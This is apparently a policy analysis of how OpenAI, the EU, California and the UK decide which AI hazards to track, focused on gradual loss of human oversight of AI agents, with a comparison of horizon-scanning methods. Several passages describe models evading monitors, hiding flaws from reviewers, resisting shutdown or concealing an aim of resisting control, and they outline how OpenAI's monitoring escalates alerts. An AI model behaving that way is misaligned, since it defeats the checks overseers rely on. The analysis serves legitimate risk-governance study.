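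OpenAI removed persuasion, which it had tracked under the first version, from the framework entirely. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) assigns it to the company's rules for model behaviour, its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse. OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit its criteria, citing its definition of severe harm, and that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. It did not say which criterion persuasion failed. A lack of measurements is unlikely to be the main reason, because OpenAI was already testing its models for persuasiveness.

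OpenAI's decision to remove persuasion matters for norm shifts because an AI system that changes many people's minds could also change what they regard as normal. If OpenAI removed it because the harm was too diffuse or too small, having a better indicator would not lead OpenAI to restore it.

### Testing the running example against the criteria

Suppose researchers ask OpenAI to track the falling share of AI agents' actions that people check. They could describe a plausible path to severe harm in which staff check less, an agent makes a dangerous change to an important system, and nobody notices in time.

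Trends such as the share of actions that people check would fail OpenAI's measurability criterion even with a perfect survey of workplaces, because OpenAI asks for tests of what a model can do, and that share depends on what people do. The criterion is looser than an ordinary indicator requirement in that OpenAI need only be able to construct a test, but stricter in that even a reliable number doesn't count unless it measures what a model can do.

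Small losses would count as severe only if OpenAI added them up. At a hypothetical $1,000 per unnoticed mistake, 200 million mistakes would cause $200 billion of damage, which is conceivable across a whole economy. The framework does not require the damage to come from one event, but its Tracked Categories mostly concern disasters that one attacker or one AI system could cause.

Whether the hazard is "net new" is also debatable. Long before 2021, people trusted autopilots and spreadsheets too much, but companies did not yet have AI agents taking thousands of actions on their behalf.

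Whether the hazard meets the last criterion, being instantaneous or irremediable, depends on which outcome the researchers describe. The early decline does not meet it, because the decline is gradual and managers can still reverse it. Theorists of gradual disempowerment worry about a later stage, when people may no longer be able to regain control, and that outcome would qualify. To have the hazard tracked while it is still easy to reverse, the researchers would have to persuade OpenAI that the early decline leads to the later stage. They would have to do this even if OpenAI removed "measurable" from its list of criteria.

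OpenAI's framework deals with oversight in two other places. First, one danger it associates with Critical self-improvement is that AI research could outpace the company's oversight. Second, it accepts effective human and AI oversight as a reason to believe that a misaligned model, one with aims its developers did not intend, could not do severe harm. If OpenAI found reasonable evidence that such a safeguard was not working as expected, it would have to review whether its safeguards were sufficient. A fall in human checking could therefore matter as a failing safeguard, even though it is not a category of its own.

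The framework does not require a hazard to have caused harm already, and OpenAI accepts that it may need significant safeguards against harms that have never occurred. This avoids part of the bias towards precedent that Casper and colleagues criticise. Automated tests give the first indication that a model has crossed a threshold, but OpenAI then makes what it calls a holistic judgement, which can draw on expert opinion and laboratory studies.

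### What OpenAI changed in 2026

Version 2 was still in use in September 2026, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had become the first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With suitable tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance.

Tracking can lead a company to delay training and spend substantial computing power on monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published two weeks before the announcement, reported that the company had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run of that kind. It had also expanded its monitoring, which required computing power equal to roughly 20% of that used by the monitored work. OpenAI attributed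 these steps to early evidence about Astra and to a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI wrote that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

The new monitoring also shows how hard it is to choose an indicator of oversight. Automatic detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts human teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Oversight is very low if the indicator is the share of actions that a person reads, but nearly complete, for the work the monitoring covers, if it is the share that some system inspects.

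OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements. When OpenAI (2026) published it on 28 May, it said that the separate Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. But the new document covers cyberattacks, weapons, "harmful manipulation" and "loss of control", some of which the older one leaves out or treats as research topics. Harmful manipulation includes influence operations and election interference, so it covers much of the persuasion category that OpenAI removed in 2025.

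OpenAI includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of property damage or losses, in a single incident. This minimum is also much lower than the one in the Preparedness Framework, where the financial threshold is hundreds of times higher.

OpenAI included manipulation in its list of hazards without a mature way to measure it, and describes its approach as exploratory. It defines three levels of severity for each of the other hazards but none for manipulation, so no published level of manipulation would stop a launch. It expects monitoring after release to work better than testing before release.

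The levels for loss of control are more detailed, although OpenAI calls most of them exploratory too. At the lowest level, a model can deceive people in narrow situations when prompted. At the middle level, it can reliably evade several kinds of monitoring and insert flaws into software that survive expert review. At the highest level, monitoring cannot reliably detect whether the model is escaping human control. All three levels describe the model's ability to defeat a check. If a team stopped checking altogether, the model's level would stay the same, even though a much weaker model could then do damage unnoticed.

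OpenAI has sometimes reversed the burden of proof for hazards already on its list. It reports treating models as having crossed a threshold, without direct evidence that they had, because it could not rule this out. Planners could adopt the same rule for a trend they had decided to watch, but it would not help them decide which trends to watch.

### The European Union

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI singles out the same four hazards as OpenAI's governance framework. The code, published in July 2025, is a voluntary guide that developers can follow to show they comply with the EU AI Act.

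Article 3(65) of the EU AI Act defines a *systemic risk* as one specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale from a model's developer to the businesses that build on the model and to their customers.

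This definition contains no death toll, probability or sum of money. The Act does use a number to select models. Under Article 51, the European Commission presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. It can also designate a model below that threshold, using criteria such as autonomy and number of users.

The code also allows qualitative evidence. Developers must estimate how likely and how severe each systemic risk is, but they may express the estimate as a verbal rating such as "moderate". The levels they set for unacceptable risk must be measurable for the four named hazards, but for any other systemic risk they may use different criteria if measurable levels are unsuitable. A hazard that is hard to measure can therefore qualify, and it faces a looser requirement if it is not one of those four.

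The code also gives speed and irreversibility less weight than OpenAI does. It treats both as characteristics that can contribute to a systemic risk but are not required for one, so a slow hazard can qualify.

The word "specific" in the definition makes it unclear whether a gradual loss of oversight counts. A developer could argue that people stop checking because their employers want faster work, which is management's fault and not the model's. A regulator could reply that people stop checking because the models have become good enough to trust, which makes the decline a direct effect of their capabilities. The code's own definition of loss of control, which OpenAI follows closely, concerns people losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model, and people who could check its work but no longer bother still have that ability.

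Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Developers must design these systems so that people can understand, override and stop them, and so that the people in charge stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Lawmakers recognised that this bias can weaken oversight, but they did not require anyone to track how often people override or correct the systems, which a planner would need to know to see a trend.

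### What a qualified alert must contain

Article 90 of the Act allows a scientific panel of independent experts to raise a concern before anyone has measured it. The panel can send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. To do so, the panel needs reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for having systemic risk.

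The panel must give reasons for its alert, which has to contain at least:

- a point of contact at the company that provides the model
- a description of the relevant facts and of the panel's reasons
- any other information that the panel considers relevant, including what it has gathered on its own initiative

The Commission may then demand documents from the company, evaluate the model and ask for changes. The panel does not have to supply a probability or an indicator. "Reason to suspect" is a low standard of proof, and a well-argued set of case reports could satisfy it.

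However, the panel must identify a model and its provider. If staff at thousands of companies check less and less of the work done by agents from a dozen developers, there is no single provider to name. The panel could pick the most widely used model and describe the trend as one of its effects, but the provider could answer that its competitors' customers behave the same way. An alert under Article 90 is therefore easier to base on weak evidence about a particular product than on strong evidence about a change in society.

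### California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they assess "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most advanced models will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident.

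The incident must also involve a model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The law is somewhat broader than OpenAI's summary of the threshold, which mentions deaths but not serious injuries.

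SB 53 requires a risk to be "foreseeable and material", which a causal argument can establish. It does not require a probability or a series of measurements. Its numerical thresholds set how large the hypothetical harm must be, so a developer can meet them with a scenario.

The "single incident" requirement excludes gradual hazards more than the numerical thresholds do. If unchecked AI work caused a thousand unrelated accidents that killed one person each, the total would be 20 times the threshold, but none of the accidents would count. Nor would two million unnoticed mistakes costing $1,000 each, though they would add up to $2 billion. The requirement does make the law easier to apply, because investigators can more easily establish the cause of one explosion than of a thousand scattered deaths.

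Lawmakers provided for one kind of early evidence about oversight. Developers must report certain "critical safety incidents" to the state, including cases where a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. The deception need not have caused a death, but it must show that catastrophic risk has materially increased. Such reports can show that models are evading checks, but not that people have stopped carrying them out.

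### Britain's register of emergencies

The British government publishes more about how it scores risks than OpenAI or the EU does. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, written for the 2023 edition of the National Risk Register, gives the fullest account.

Each of the five likelihood bands covers risks roughly five times as likely as those in the band below. For impact, officials score each of the seven kinds of damage from 0 to 5, according to how widespread, large and lasting it would be, and combine the scores into one. They also rate their confidence in the results, considering the quality of the evidence and the assumptions behind it.

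Britain's risk register includes scores for some damage that is hard to count, such as public outrage, changes in people's behaviour and the loss of British influence abroad. These scores rely on a good deal of judgement, so having diffuse effects does not automatically exclude a hazard from the register.

The numbers can also be very uncertain. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that in the 2026 edition the likelihood of a large digital outage ranges from 1% to above 25%, which spans three of the five likelihood bands, and its impact ranges from moderate to catastrophic. An official who had to meet an indicator requirement of this kind would need a defensible range rather than a precise estimate.

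Officials can score an emergency even when nobody has identified its cause. The UK government's guide to the 2026 register gives "Disease X", a future pandemic from an unknown pathogen, a 5–25% likelihood and the highest impact score, assuming that up to half of the population develops symptoms. Nobody can measure Disease X, but past pandemics give some idea of how often new ones occur. A national loss of oversight over AI has no comparable history, so the owner of that risk would have much less evidence to base a score on.

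Loss of oversight is also a trend, so it does not fit a register of discrete events. An official could instead write a scenario in which an AI agent makes a change that nobody reviews and a national payment system fails. But that scenario is largely a digital outage, which the register already covers, so loss of oversight would be one of several causes of an existing entry.

The scoring may hide the trend even there. Suppose, with invented figures, that a decline in checking raises the five-year probability of a national outage from 6% to 20%. The probability has more than tripled, but both figures fall in the 5–25% band, so the likelihood score stays at 4.

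The Cabinet Office does not focus much on causes because it wants a representative set of risks, rather than a full list, to help planners prepare for consequences that many emergencies share. Backup systems and repair teams are useful whether an outage starts with a careless engineer, an attacker or an AI agent. But they do nothing to preserve people's ability to check AI systems, so a planner who prepares only for consequences will miss the chance to prevent the loss of that ability.

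### What the July 2026 edition added

The guide lists seven additions to the register. Three concern digital systems directly: a cyberattack on data infrastructure, other disruption to data infrastructure, and digital resilience failure. The others are a cyberattack on water infrastructure, interference in democracy, disruption to the criminal justice system, and accidental damage to the gas transmission network. Defence Online also counts seven new risks but includes a cyberattack on police systems, which the guide omits. No addition on either list concerns loss of control or oversight.

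Other changes besides digital resilience failure also followed events. Officials drew on reported attacks on the water sector for the new water entry, and on the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal when they revised the risk of a national power cut. A hazard that has not yet caused such an event is less likely to attract attention, whatever the formal criteria.

The entry on democratic interference comes closest to including a slow change in society. According to Infosecurity Magazine, it covers attacks on election infrastructure, harassment of candidates and "deterioration of the online information space". This deterioration is gradual and has no obvious unit of measurement. Officials included it by attaching it to something recognisable, interference with the democratic process. Advocates of planning for norm shifts might try the same approach.

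Officials also removed the disruption of Russian gas supplies from the register because Britain now depends less on Russian gas. False alarms do less harm when an office regularly removes entries that no longer belong, because admitting a doubtful trend then commits it to less.

### The analysis of slow risks

The UK government's 2020 risk register included slow risks. Officials left them out of the classified 2022 assessment, and the 2023 register also omitted them. When the government published the Chronic Risks Analysis in July 2025, slow risks had been missing from its main assessment for about three years.

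Some of the risks that lost their place were well measured. According to the Cabinet Office, serious and organised crime cost Britain at least £37 billion a year, and resistance to antibiotics and similar drugs caused an estimated 7,600 deaths there annually. Both had better figures than many emergencies on the register, but officials excluded them because they were continuous; crime was reclassified as a chronic risk and dropped from the scored entries. This is strong evidence that slowness alone can keep a hazard out of planning. Anyone comparing measured with unmeasured hazards needs to allow for slowness, because unmeasured hazards are often slow too.

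The Chronic Risks Analysis was the government's remedy. Because chronic risks are systemic and enduring, officials gave them no likelihood scores, and *AI Scenarios 2030* has none either. Each assessment describes the current evidence, short-term trajectories, longer-term uncertainties and connections with other risks.

The government explains how it assessed the risks more fully than how it chose them. It consulted officials and outside experts, but the analysis contains no threshold that a candidate had to pass, so outsiders cannot tell what would be enough to add another risk. The process can also admit a hazard before it has been assessed. The use of end-to-end encryption, one of the 26 risks, is listed without an assessment because the government was still reviewing the subject.

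The AI entry is four pages long. It discusses biased decisions, tampering with training data, privacy, copyright, disinformation, fraud, child abuse material, cyberattacks, job losses, global inequality and energy use. Its longer-term concerns are unemployment and an arms race between countries. It does not mention loss of oversight or control.

The entry's closest reference to lost oversight is a warning that rapid progress may end up "outpacing safety measures". Officials also mention deskilling, but only as something that could make certain jobs more accessible. Deskilling is also a likely cause of lost oversight, since people who never learn a job may be unable to check an AI system that does it. The one statistic officials highlight is that the computing power used to train AI models doubles every three to four months. This is a good indicator of how fast developers are scaling up their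 models, but it doesn't measure how people supervise them.

The omission counts against the simple claim that indicator requirements keep such hazards out. The government had set aside its demand for probabilities and used workshops and causal maps instead, yet the result still omitted loss of oversight. But one omission does not show that futures methods are poor at finding this hazard. The entry is short, AI agents were less widespread in mid-2025 than they are now, and officials may have thought the subject belonged on a specialist list.

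The method could have led them to this risk. The analysis advises organisations to combine several chronic risks, at random if necessary, and imagine the consequences up to 20 years ahead. In the government's example, criminals use AI to design ransomware while companies struggle to hire people who can defend against it. Workshop participants could combine the same two risks, AI and a skills shortage, and imagine a company where nobody is left who can check what its AI agents do.

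Whenever the government updates its national assessment and register, the owners of emergency risks must show how the risks in the Chronic Risks Analysis make those emergencies worse. This could be a useful way to include an unmeasured trend, because a department could explain how declining human checks make outages more likely without first counting the checks. But because of the omission, officials who rely on the AI entry will find nothing there to prompt them to do this. The government plans to publish its next analysis before the end of the current Parliament, which could last until 2029.

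### The separate AI risk register

Loss-of-control scenarios do appear on another government list, the science department's AI risk register. Jarvis cited the register in his parliamentary answer of February 2026 and said it covers the "full spectrum" of AI risks to the UK, in national security, defence, the economy and society.

The answer therefore shows that the British government has not ignored loss of control. But Jarvis did not explain how a hazard gets onto the register or whether officials must estimate its probability. He also did not define loss of control, and may have meant only a sudden escape by a powerful model, not a slow decline in human checking.

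Which list a hazard is on also matters. The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), a progress report published with the July register, discusses AI's effects on the economy, jobs and social trust, along with cyberattacks and deepfakes, but does not mention loss of oversight. Health managers, local emergency planners and businesses work from the general documents, and many of them will soon supervise AI agents, if they do not already. A scenario on a departmental register may shape research policy without ever reaching them.

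### From written criteria to decisions

Published criteria show which questions an organisation has committed to asking. They are weaker evidence of what its planners did, because all these documents leave room for judgement. At OpenAI, the company's leaders make the decisions after receiving recommendations from the Safety Advisory Group. In the public version of Britain's risk register, officials group some of the most sensitive risks together and give each group an average score.

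Astra illustrates the difficulty. For a model at the Critical cybersecurity threshold, the OpenAI framework calls for a halt to further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused some training, delayed its largest run and continued with smaller ones under new controls. Whether this satisfied the rule depends on when the new controls counted as adequate safeguards, which an outsider cannot determine from the framework.

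Even who applies the criteria can be disputed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, writes that the Financial Times reported the team's disbandment in July. OpenAI contested the report, saying the team still existed. The wording of the five criteria was the same either way, but a hazard is more likely to be admitted if somebody has the time and authority to argue for it.

The largest gap in the documents is that they rarely record the hazards planners rejected. Testing for systematic exclusion requires the number of rejected hazards as well as the number admitted. OpenAI, unusually, named a hazard it rejected when it removed persuasion, and gave at least part of its reasoning. The British government publishes its 26 chronic risks but not the candidates its experts considered and rejected, so outsiders cannot tell whether loss of oversight was among those rejected.

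## Two ways of scanning the horizon and their track records

Officials can admit or reject only the hazards brought to their attention, so the way they search affects which ones they consider. In *indicator-based scanning*, planners track chosen quantities and react when one crosses a set threshold. In *narrative-based scanning*, they combine observations into causal accounts or scenarios. Many planning offices use both methods, but the two produce very different documents, and researchers have checked their results in different ways.

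### Watching a number

A river authority monitoring flood risk uses a simple form of indicator-based scanning. After choosing the hazard, it picks a quantity to measure, such as the water height at a bridge, works out a baseline from past readings, and sets a threshold for warning residents. Staff then read the gauge and issue a warning if the water reaches the threshold. Intelligence services use lists of warning indicators in much the same way.

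Each step is harder with AI agents. A planner who suspects that people are checking less of the agents' work could track how many actions a person approves, how long people take to approve them, or how much freedom companies give the agents. The Government Office for Science describes an attempt to measure this freedom in the evidence behind *AI Scenarios 2030*. The AI Security Institute examined more than 1,000 public interfaces that let AI systems use outside tools, and sorted them into five levels of autonomy. Finance interfaces that appeared between December 2024 and July 2025 increasingly let AI systems trade and transfer assets, not just read and analyse data.

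Researchers could repeat that count every few months, which makes it a promising indicator. It is still a proxy for oversight, because it records what an agent could do. For example, a bank might connect an agent to a trading tool but have an employee approve every trade.

Setting the threshold means balancing false alarms against missed declines. Suppose a department takes a random sample of 400 agent actions each quarter and will act if people checked fewer than 30% of them. If the true share is 33%, the sample will fall below 30% by chance about one time in ten, causing a false alarm. If the true share is 27%, the sample will stay above the threshold about 9% of the time, and the department will miss the decline. Requiring two low readings in a row would cut false alarms to about 1%, but raise misses to about 17% and delay any response by three months. Which rule is better depends on how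 harmful the department considers each error and the delay.

Monitoring an indicator requires someone to keep measuring it in the same way. When Anthropic made automatic approval the default in its coding agent in August 2026, an indicator based on users' approvals would have dropped sharply, and planners would have had to work out how much of the drop came from the new setting. The planned response also needs an owner, a budget and a date before the measurement comes in, or crossing the threshold will lead only to discussion.

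### Collecting weak signals

The business strategy scholar Igor Ansoff popularized the term "weak signals" in 1975, two years after an oil embargo caught many large companies unprepared. He argued that a company that waits for full information before planning will often act too late. He advised managers to match their response to what they know. When they have only a vague sense of a threat, they can watch more closely and keep their options open. As they learn its source and the form it will take, they can move on to more expensive measures.

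*Reporting Horizon Scanning Studies*, an article on scans in medicine, lists what scanners look for besides weak signals, including established trends, sudden breaks and "wild cards", which are unlikely events with large effects. Scanners collect these from news reports, research papers, conversations and any other available source. They then discard duplicates and group related observations. They may group a software tester's complaint with a change in an insurance contract and a new default setting.

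The scanners next propose a causal account of what is producing the signals and what might follow. This is the riskiest step, because people can connect almost any set of observations with a plausible story. Experts from outside the team therefore challenge the account, suggest other explanations and rank it against them. Finally, planners combine the surviving accounts into a few contrasting scenarios and ask how their policies would fare in each.

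Scans also differ in how much the scanners decide before they start. In an issue-centred scan, they know what sort of thing they are looking for. Health services run these scans to find new devices, tests and medicines before hospitals ask for them. *The Early Awareness and Alert System in Sweden* describes the usual steps. Staff identify new technologies, filter them, set priorities, predict their effects and pass the results to decision-makers.

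An open-ended scan starts with a much wider question. BES-Net's *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026* describes a panel of scientists, policymakers and practitioners that meets every year to look for developments that could affect nature but may not yet be on policy agendas. Its latest list of 15 issues includes new AI tools, shifts in the demand for food, changes in the oceans and forest finance. A panel looking only for threats to forests, for example, would have had little reason to read about AI.

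An open-ended scan can find a hazard that nobody has named, but it involves reading a lot of irrelevant material. Issue-centred scanners can go deeper and deliberately look for contrary evidence, although they may be too ready to find the trend they are looking for. Indicator-based scanning is always issue-centred, because nobody can take a baseline for a hazard they haven't thought of.

### The running example, written up twice

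Suppose two teams report to the same department on whether people are checking less of what AI agents do at work. The indicator-based team has run its survey for several quarters. Its entry, with invented figures, might read:

> Human checking of AI agents' actions is measured as the share of actions that a person approved, changed or stopped before they took effect, in a random sample of 400 from participating companies' logs. The baseline was 50%, and the latest reading is 34%, plus or minus 5 points. If the share falls below 30% in two consecutive quarters, which has not happened yet, the department will consult on a duty to keep logs.

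The narrative-based team has no survey, but can draw on real observations about coding agents:

> *People may be losing the habit of checking AI agents.* Agents can produce more work than staff have time to read. Users of one coding agent approved 97% of its requests for permission, and its developer has since made automatic approval the default on most plans. If reviewers rarely find a mistake, managers may give them other work. Recruits who never learn to do a job themselves will then struggle to judge an agent's work, and a serious error could spread before anyone notices. However, fewer open-source projects now accept every agent-written change without review, and automatic checks may catch more mistakes than tired reviewers did. The panel finds the account plausible and would reconsider it if companies began to hire more reviewers.

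An official could present the indicator-based entry in a budget meeting alongside figures on fraud or floods. It gives the size of the change, the margin of error and the point at which the department will act. It doesn't show why the share fell or what happens to people's skills. The fall may have occurred because staff stopped paying attention or because their companies installed a good automatic monitor, and the reading would be 34% either way. Companies that agree to share their logs may also be unusually careful, in which case the true share is lower.

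The narrative entry explains how the decline could reinforce itself and identifies the stage that would be hardest to reverse, when nobody is left who can judge the work. An official could not tell from it whether that stage is two years away or twenty. The causal chain depends on several steps the panel considers possible, and the evidence comes almost entirely from programming. The condition for reconsidering is also weak, because companies might hire reviewers for many reasons.

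Under an indicator requirement, the department would admit the survey result and send back the narrative. But the narrative team could have written its entry before anyone had designed a survey, and the entry is the best reason to fund one.

### The British AI scenarios

The British government used the narrative method in *AI Scenarios 2030*, published in June 2026. The Government Office for Science wrote it with the AI Security Institute and the science department, updating scenarios from 2023.

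The 2023 team consulted more than 70 experts and chose five "critical uncertainties", factors that matter a great deal to the future of AI but that nobody can predict with confidence. It described two plausible extremes for each factor in 2030, which gave 32 combinations. The team checked every outcome against every other and removed combinations that were implausible or incoherent, leaving 13. The experts then voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative, not the most likely, so the vote could have excluded a probable but unremarkable future.

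For the 2026 edition, the office kept the factors broadly the same, but reviewers persuaded it to separate AI adoption from AI's effect on jobs. The six factors are now capability, distribution and access, security, adoption, labour displacement and global cooperation. The office scored each from 1 to 5, rewrote all the scenarios and replaced one with a more hopeful one. Starting again with two extremes for each factor would have produced 64 combinations to sort through.

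The table gives the scores for security, where 5 is the safest, and adoption, along with what each scenario describes about control and dependence.

| Scenario | Security | Adoption | AI outside human control | People's dependence on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 4 | 1 | Agents sometimes surprise their operators, for example by deleting emails | Workers check on agents periodically; many young people rely on AI companions |
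| Open Frontier | 2 | 3 | Operators occasionally lose control of systems that gather resources and evade shutdown | Workers check on agents periodically |
| Augmented Growth | 5 | 4 | Systems generally act as intended, after dangerous incidents led to better safety work | People take part in most tasks, but their skills decline and many struggle when AI fails |
| Transformation Economy | 4 | 5 | Systems generally act as intended | People approve the main decisions but overrule AI less and less |
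| Take-Off | 1 | 4 | The leading system hides its aim of resisting control and runs critical systems | People almost always approve advice they struggle to understand |

The Transformation Economy scenario has a security score of 4 out of 5, yet people in it gradually lose their influence over decisions. The security scale covers whether AI systems behave as intended, stay within human control and resist misuse. The score does not fall when people stop overruling a well-behaved system, so a minister who compared the scenarios by their scores would miss the loss of influence. The office describes this loss in the section on jobs, and adds in its outlook to 2040 that people will probably lose more influence even if the systems remain secure.

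The narrative method can therefore pick up a slow loss of oversight, which the AI entry in the government's Chronic Risks Analysis had left out a year earlier. The office suggests that oversight may be lost because companies skip human checks that slow their work and make them less competitive, and because automation becomes too fast for a person to follow. It says people could lose control altogether by handing over more and more decisions, through harmful action by AI systems with aims of their own, or through malfunctions in systems that run essential services. It includes both AI outside human control and human dependence on AI among the harms that could be significant even without dramatic improvements in capability.

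The office gave the scenarios no likelihoods and expects the real future to mix elements of all five, so no outcome in 2030 could show that the set was wrong. The scenarios can therefore help planners find weaknesses in a policy, but they are nearly useless for deciding which weakness to spend money on first. The office's key findings, however, include the forecast that AI systems will likely be more autonomous in 2030 than they are now.

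Departments also choose which scenarios to use. The Department of Health and Social Care adapted Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off for its planning, treated advanced AI as a certainty, and tested its versions in interviews with clinicians, regulators and others. It left out Open Frontier, in which operators lose control of AI systems even though progress has slowed. A department that plans for loss of control only from very advanced AI may not expect it from the less advanced systems already in its hospitals.

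### What became of flagged issues

Few organisations check whether the topics they flagged turned out to matter. William Sutherland and his colleagues, who run the annual conservation scan, did so in *Ten Years On* (2019). In 2009 their panel had chosen 15 issues that were little known but could have large effects on biodiversity. The team traced each one through the scientific literature and the news.

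Five of the issues had achieved widespread prominence and effects, among them microplastic pollution, synthetic meat and the use of mobile sensors to monitor the environment. Six had produced moderate effects, one had produced low effects, and three had not emerged. The panel was therefore right about a third of its issues if only the first group counts, or about 73% if moderate effects count too. The sample is also small. If the 15 issues were a random sample of what such panels choose, five in 15 would be compatible with a long-run rate anywhere from about 12% to 62%.

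A planning office could accept either figure. In the earlier illustrative calculation, an office that used narrative evidence raised two false alarms for each serious trend it caught, the same ratio as the conservation panel's on the stricter count. That is tolerable if planners would respond to a new issue only by watching it or paying for a study. They should still assume the result overstates the panel's success, because the people who ran the scan also graded it, and because the team measured attention as well as harm. Synthetic meat has been in the news a good deal, but an issue can get attention without doing much harm.

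Naming a research priority does not guarantee that anyone will study it. *Ten-year assessment of the 100 priority questions for global biodiversity conservation* used the number of review articles as a proxy for research effort, and found relatively few reviews over a decade on some questions that people considered highly relevant. These questions were mainly about managing freshwater ecosystems, the effects of conservation projects, and the role of social structures in how people treat the environment. A norm shift is similar to the last of these topics. If researchers neglect such questions even after experts have called them priorities, officials who wait for a measurement may wait a very long time.

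The evidence from health services concerns a narrower task. *PD155 RedETS Horizon Scanning* (Puñal-Riobóo, López-Loureiro and colleagues, 2025) evaluated a Spanish programme that looks for new medical technologies other than drugs. Staff search research databases, the medical press and other sources, a working group and clinicians screen the results, and the programme ranks them with a scoring tool. Between 2016 and 2023 it identified 338 technologies, most of them treatments or diagnostic tests.

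In a preliminary analysis of the scan's three main sources, 31% of the technologies had later received a full assessment, and the scan had identified each of them three years before its assessment. That much lead time is useful to a hospital system, and would also be useful to a department worried about AI oversight.

The other 69% were not all false alarms. A technology found in 2023 had little time to reach a full assessment, and some may have mattered without getting one. The successes are also uncertain, because the agencies in the Spanish network write full assessments themselves, so flagging a technology may have helped bring about the assessment that later counted as a success. Puñal-Riobóo and colleagues also do not report how many fully assessed technologies the scan had missed, the figure that would matter most to a planner worried about wrongful exclusion.

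Medical technologies are also easier to spot than changes in behaviour. A new device has a name, a manufacturer who wants to sell it and, usually, a published trial. The Spanish programme learned of about a fifth of the technologies it identified from industry. But a company has no commercial reason to announce that its staff have stopped reading what their AI agents write.

### How forecasts of AI turned out

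Forecasts of indicators are easier to grade. At the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey about how AI would develop by the end of the year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports the scored answers. Most respondents had some experience in AI, though usually five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

| Quantity at the end of 2025 | When forecasters answered | Median forecast | Outcome |
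|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research tasks (human experts = 1) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Software problems solved | 55%, later 72% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity competition tasks solved | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Everyday computer tasks completed | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics problems solved (FrontierMath) | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
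| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasters predicted results on most tests of AI capability well but did much worse on real-world effects. They expected about half the revenue that the companies earned and about three times the public concern that pollsters found. Epoch AI suggests that this is because they had less good data on real-world effects to extrapolate from. If that is right, numerical forecasts are most reliable for trends that somebody already measures well and least reliable for changes in society. The question about public concern is the only one in the survey that comes close to measuring a norm shift.

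The survey also asked for the probability that OpenAI would raise its risk ratings. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the autonomy of its models and 30% for weapons, and OpenAI raised all three. A common way to grade such answers is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, where an outcome counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't:

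(0.40² + 0.35² + 0.70²) / 3 ≈ 0.26

A perfect forecaster would score 0, and someone who answered 50% every time would score 0.25. The forecasters did no better than 0.25, but three related questions are far too few to conclude that they are bad at forecasting. Nobody could grade a fourth question, on persuasion, because OpenAI removed that category from its framework during the year.

Loss of control was one of the survey's themes, and the closest question was about the autonomy rating. That rating describes what a model can do, so a forecaster could predict it perfectly without knowing whether people were supervising the models.

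Other groups were much further off. Participants in the 2022 tournament that produced the widely quoted extinction estimates also made short-term forecasts, and 38 of the 172 questions now have answers. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%. Across that question and three AI tests, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

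Participants underestimated some technologies but overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air in 2024. The median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Planners therefore can't correct for bias by assuming that technology always moves faster than forecasters expect.

The tournament also compared people with two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and another that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters beat neither rule. The median of all their forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, but it still did not beat the extended trend. With a good series of past readings, extending the trend might therefore be as accurate as asking the panel, but an unmeasured trend has no past readings to extend. This gives planners more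 reason to collect indicators and less reason to ask an expert for a number when there is no indicator.

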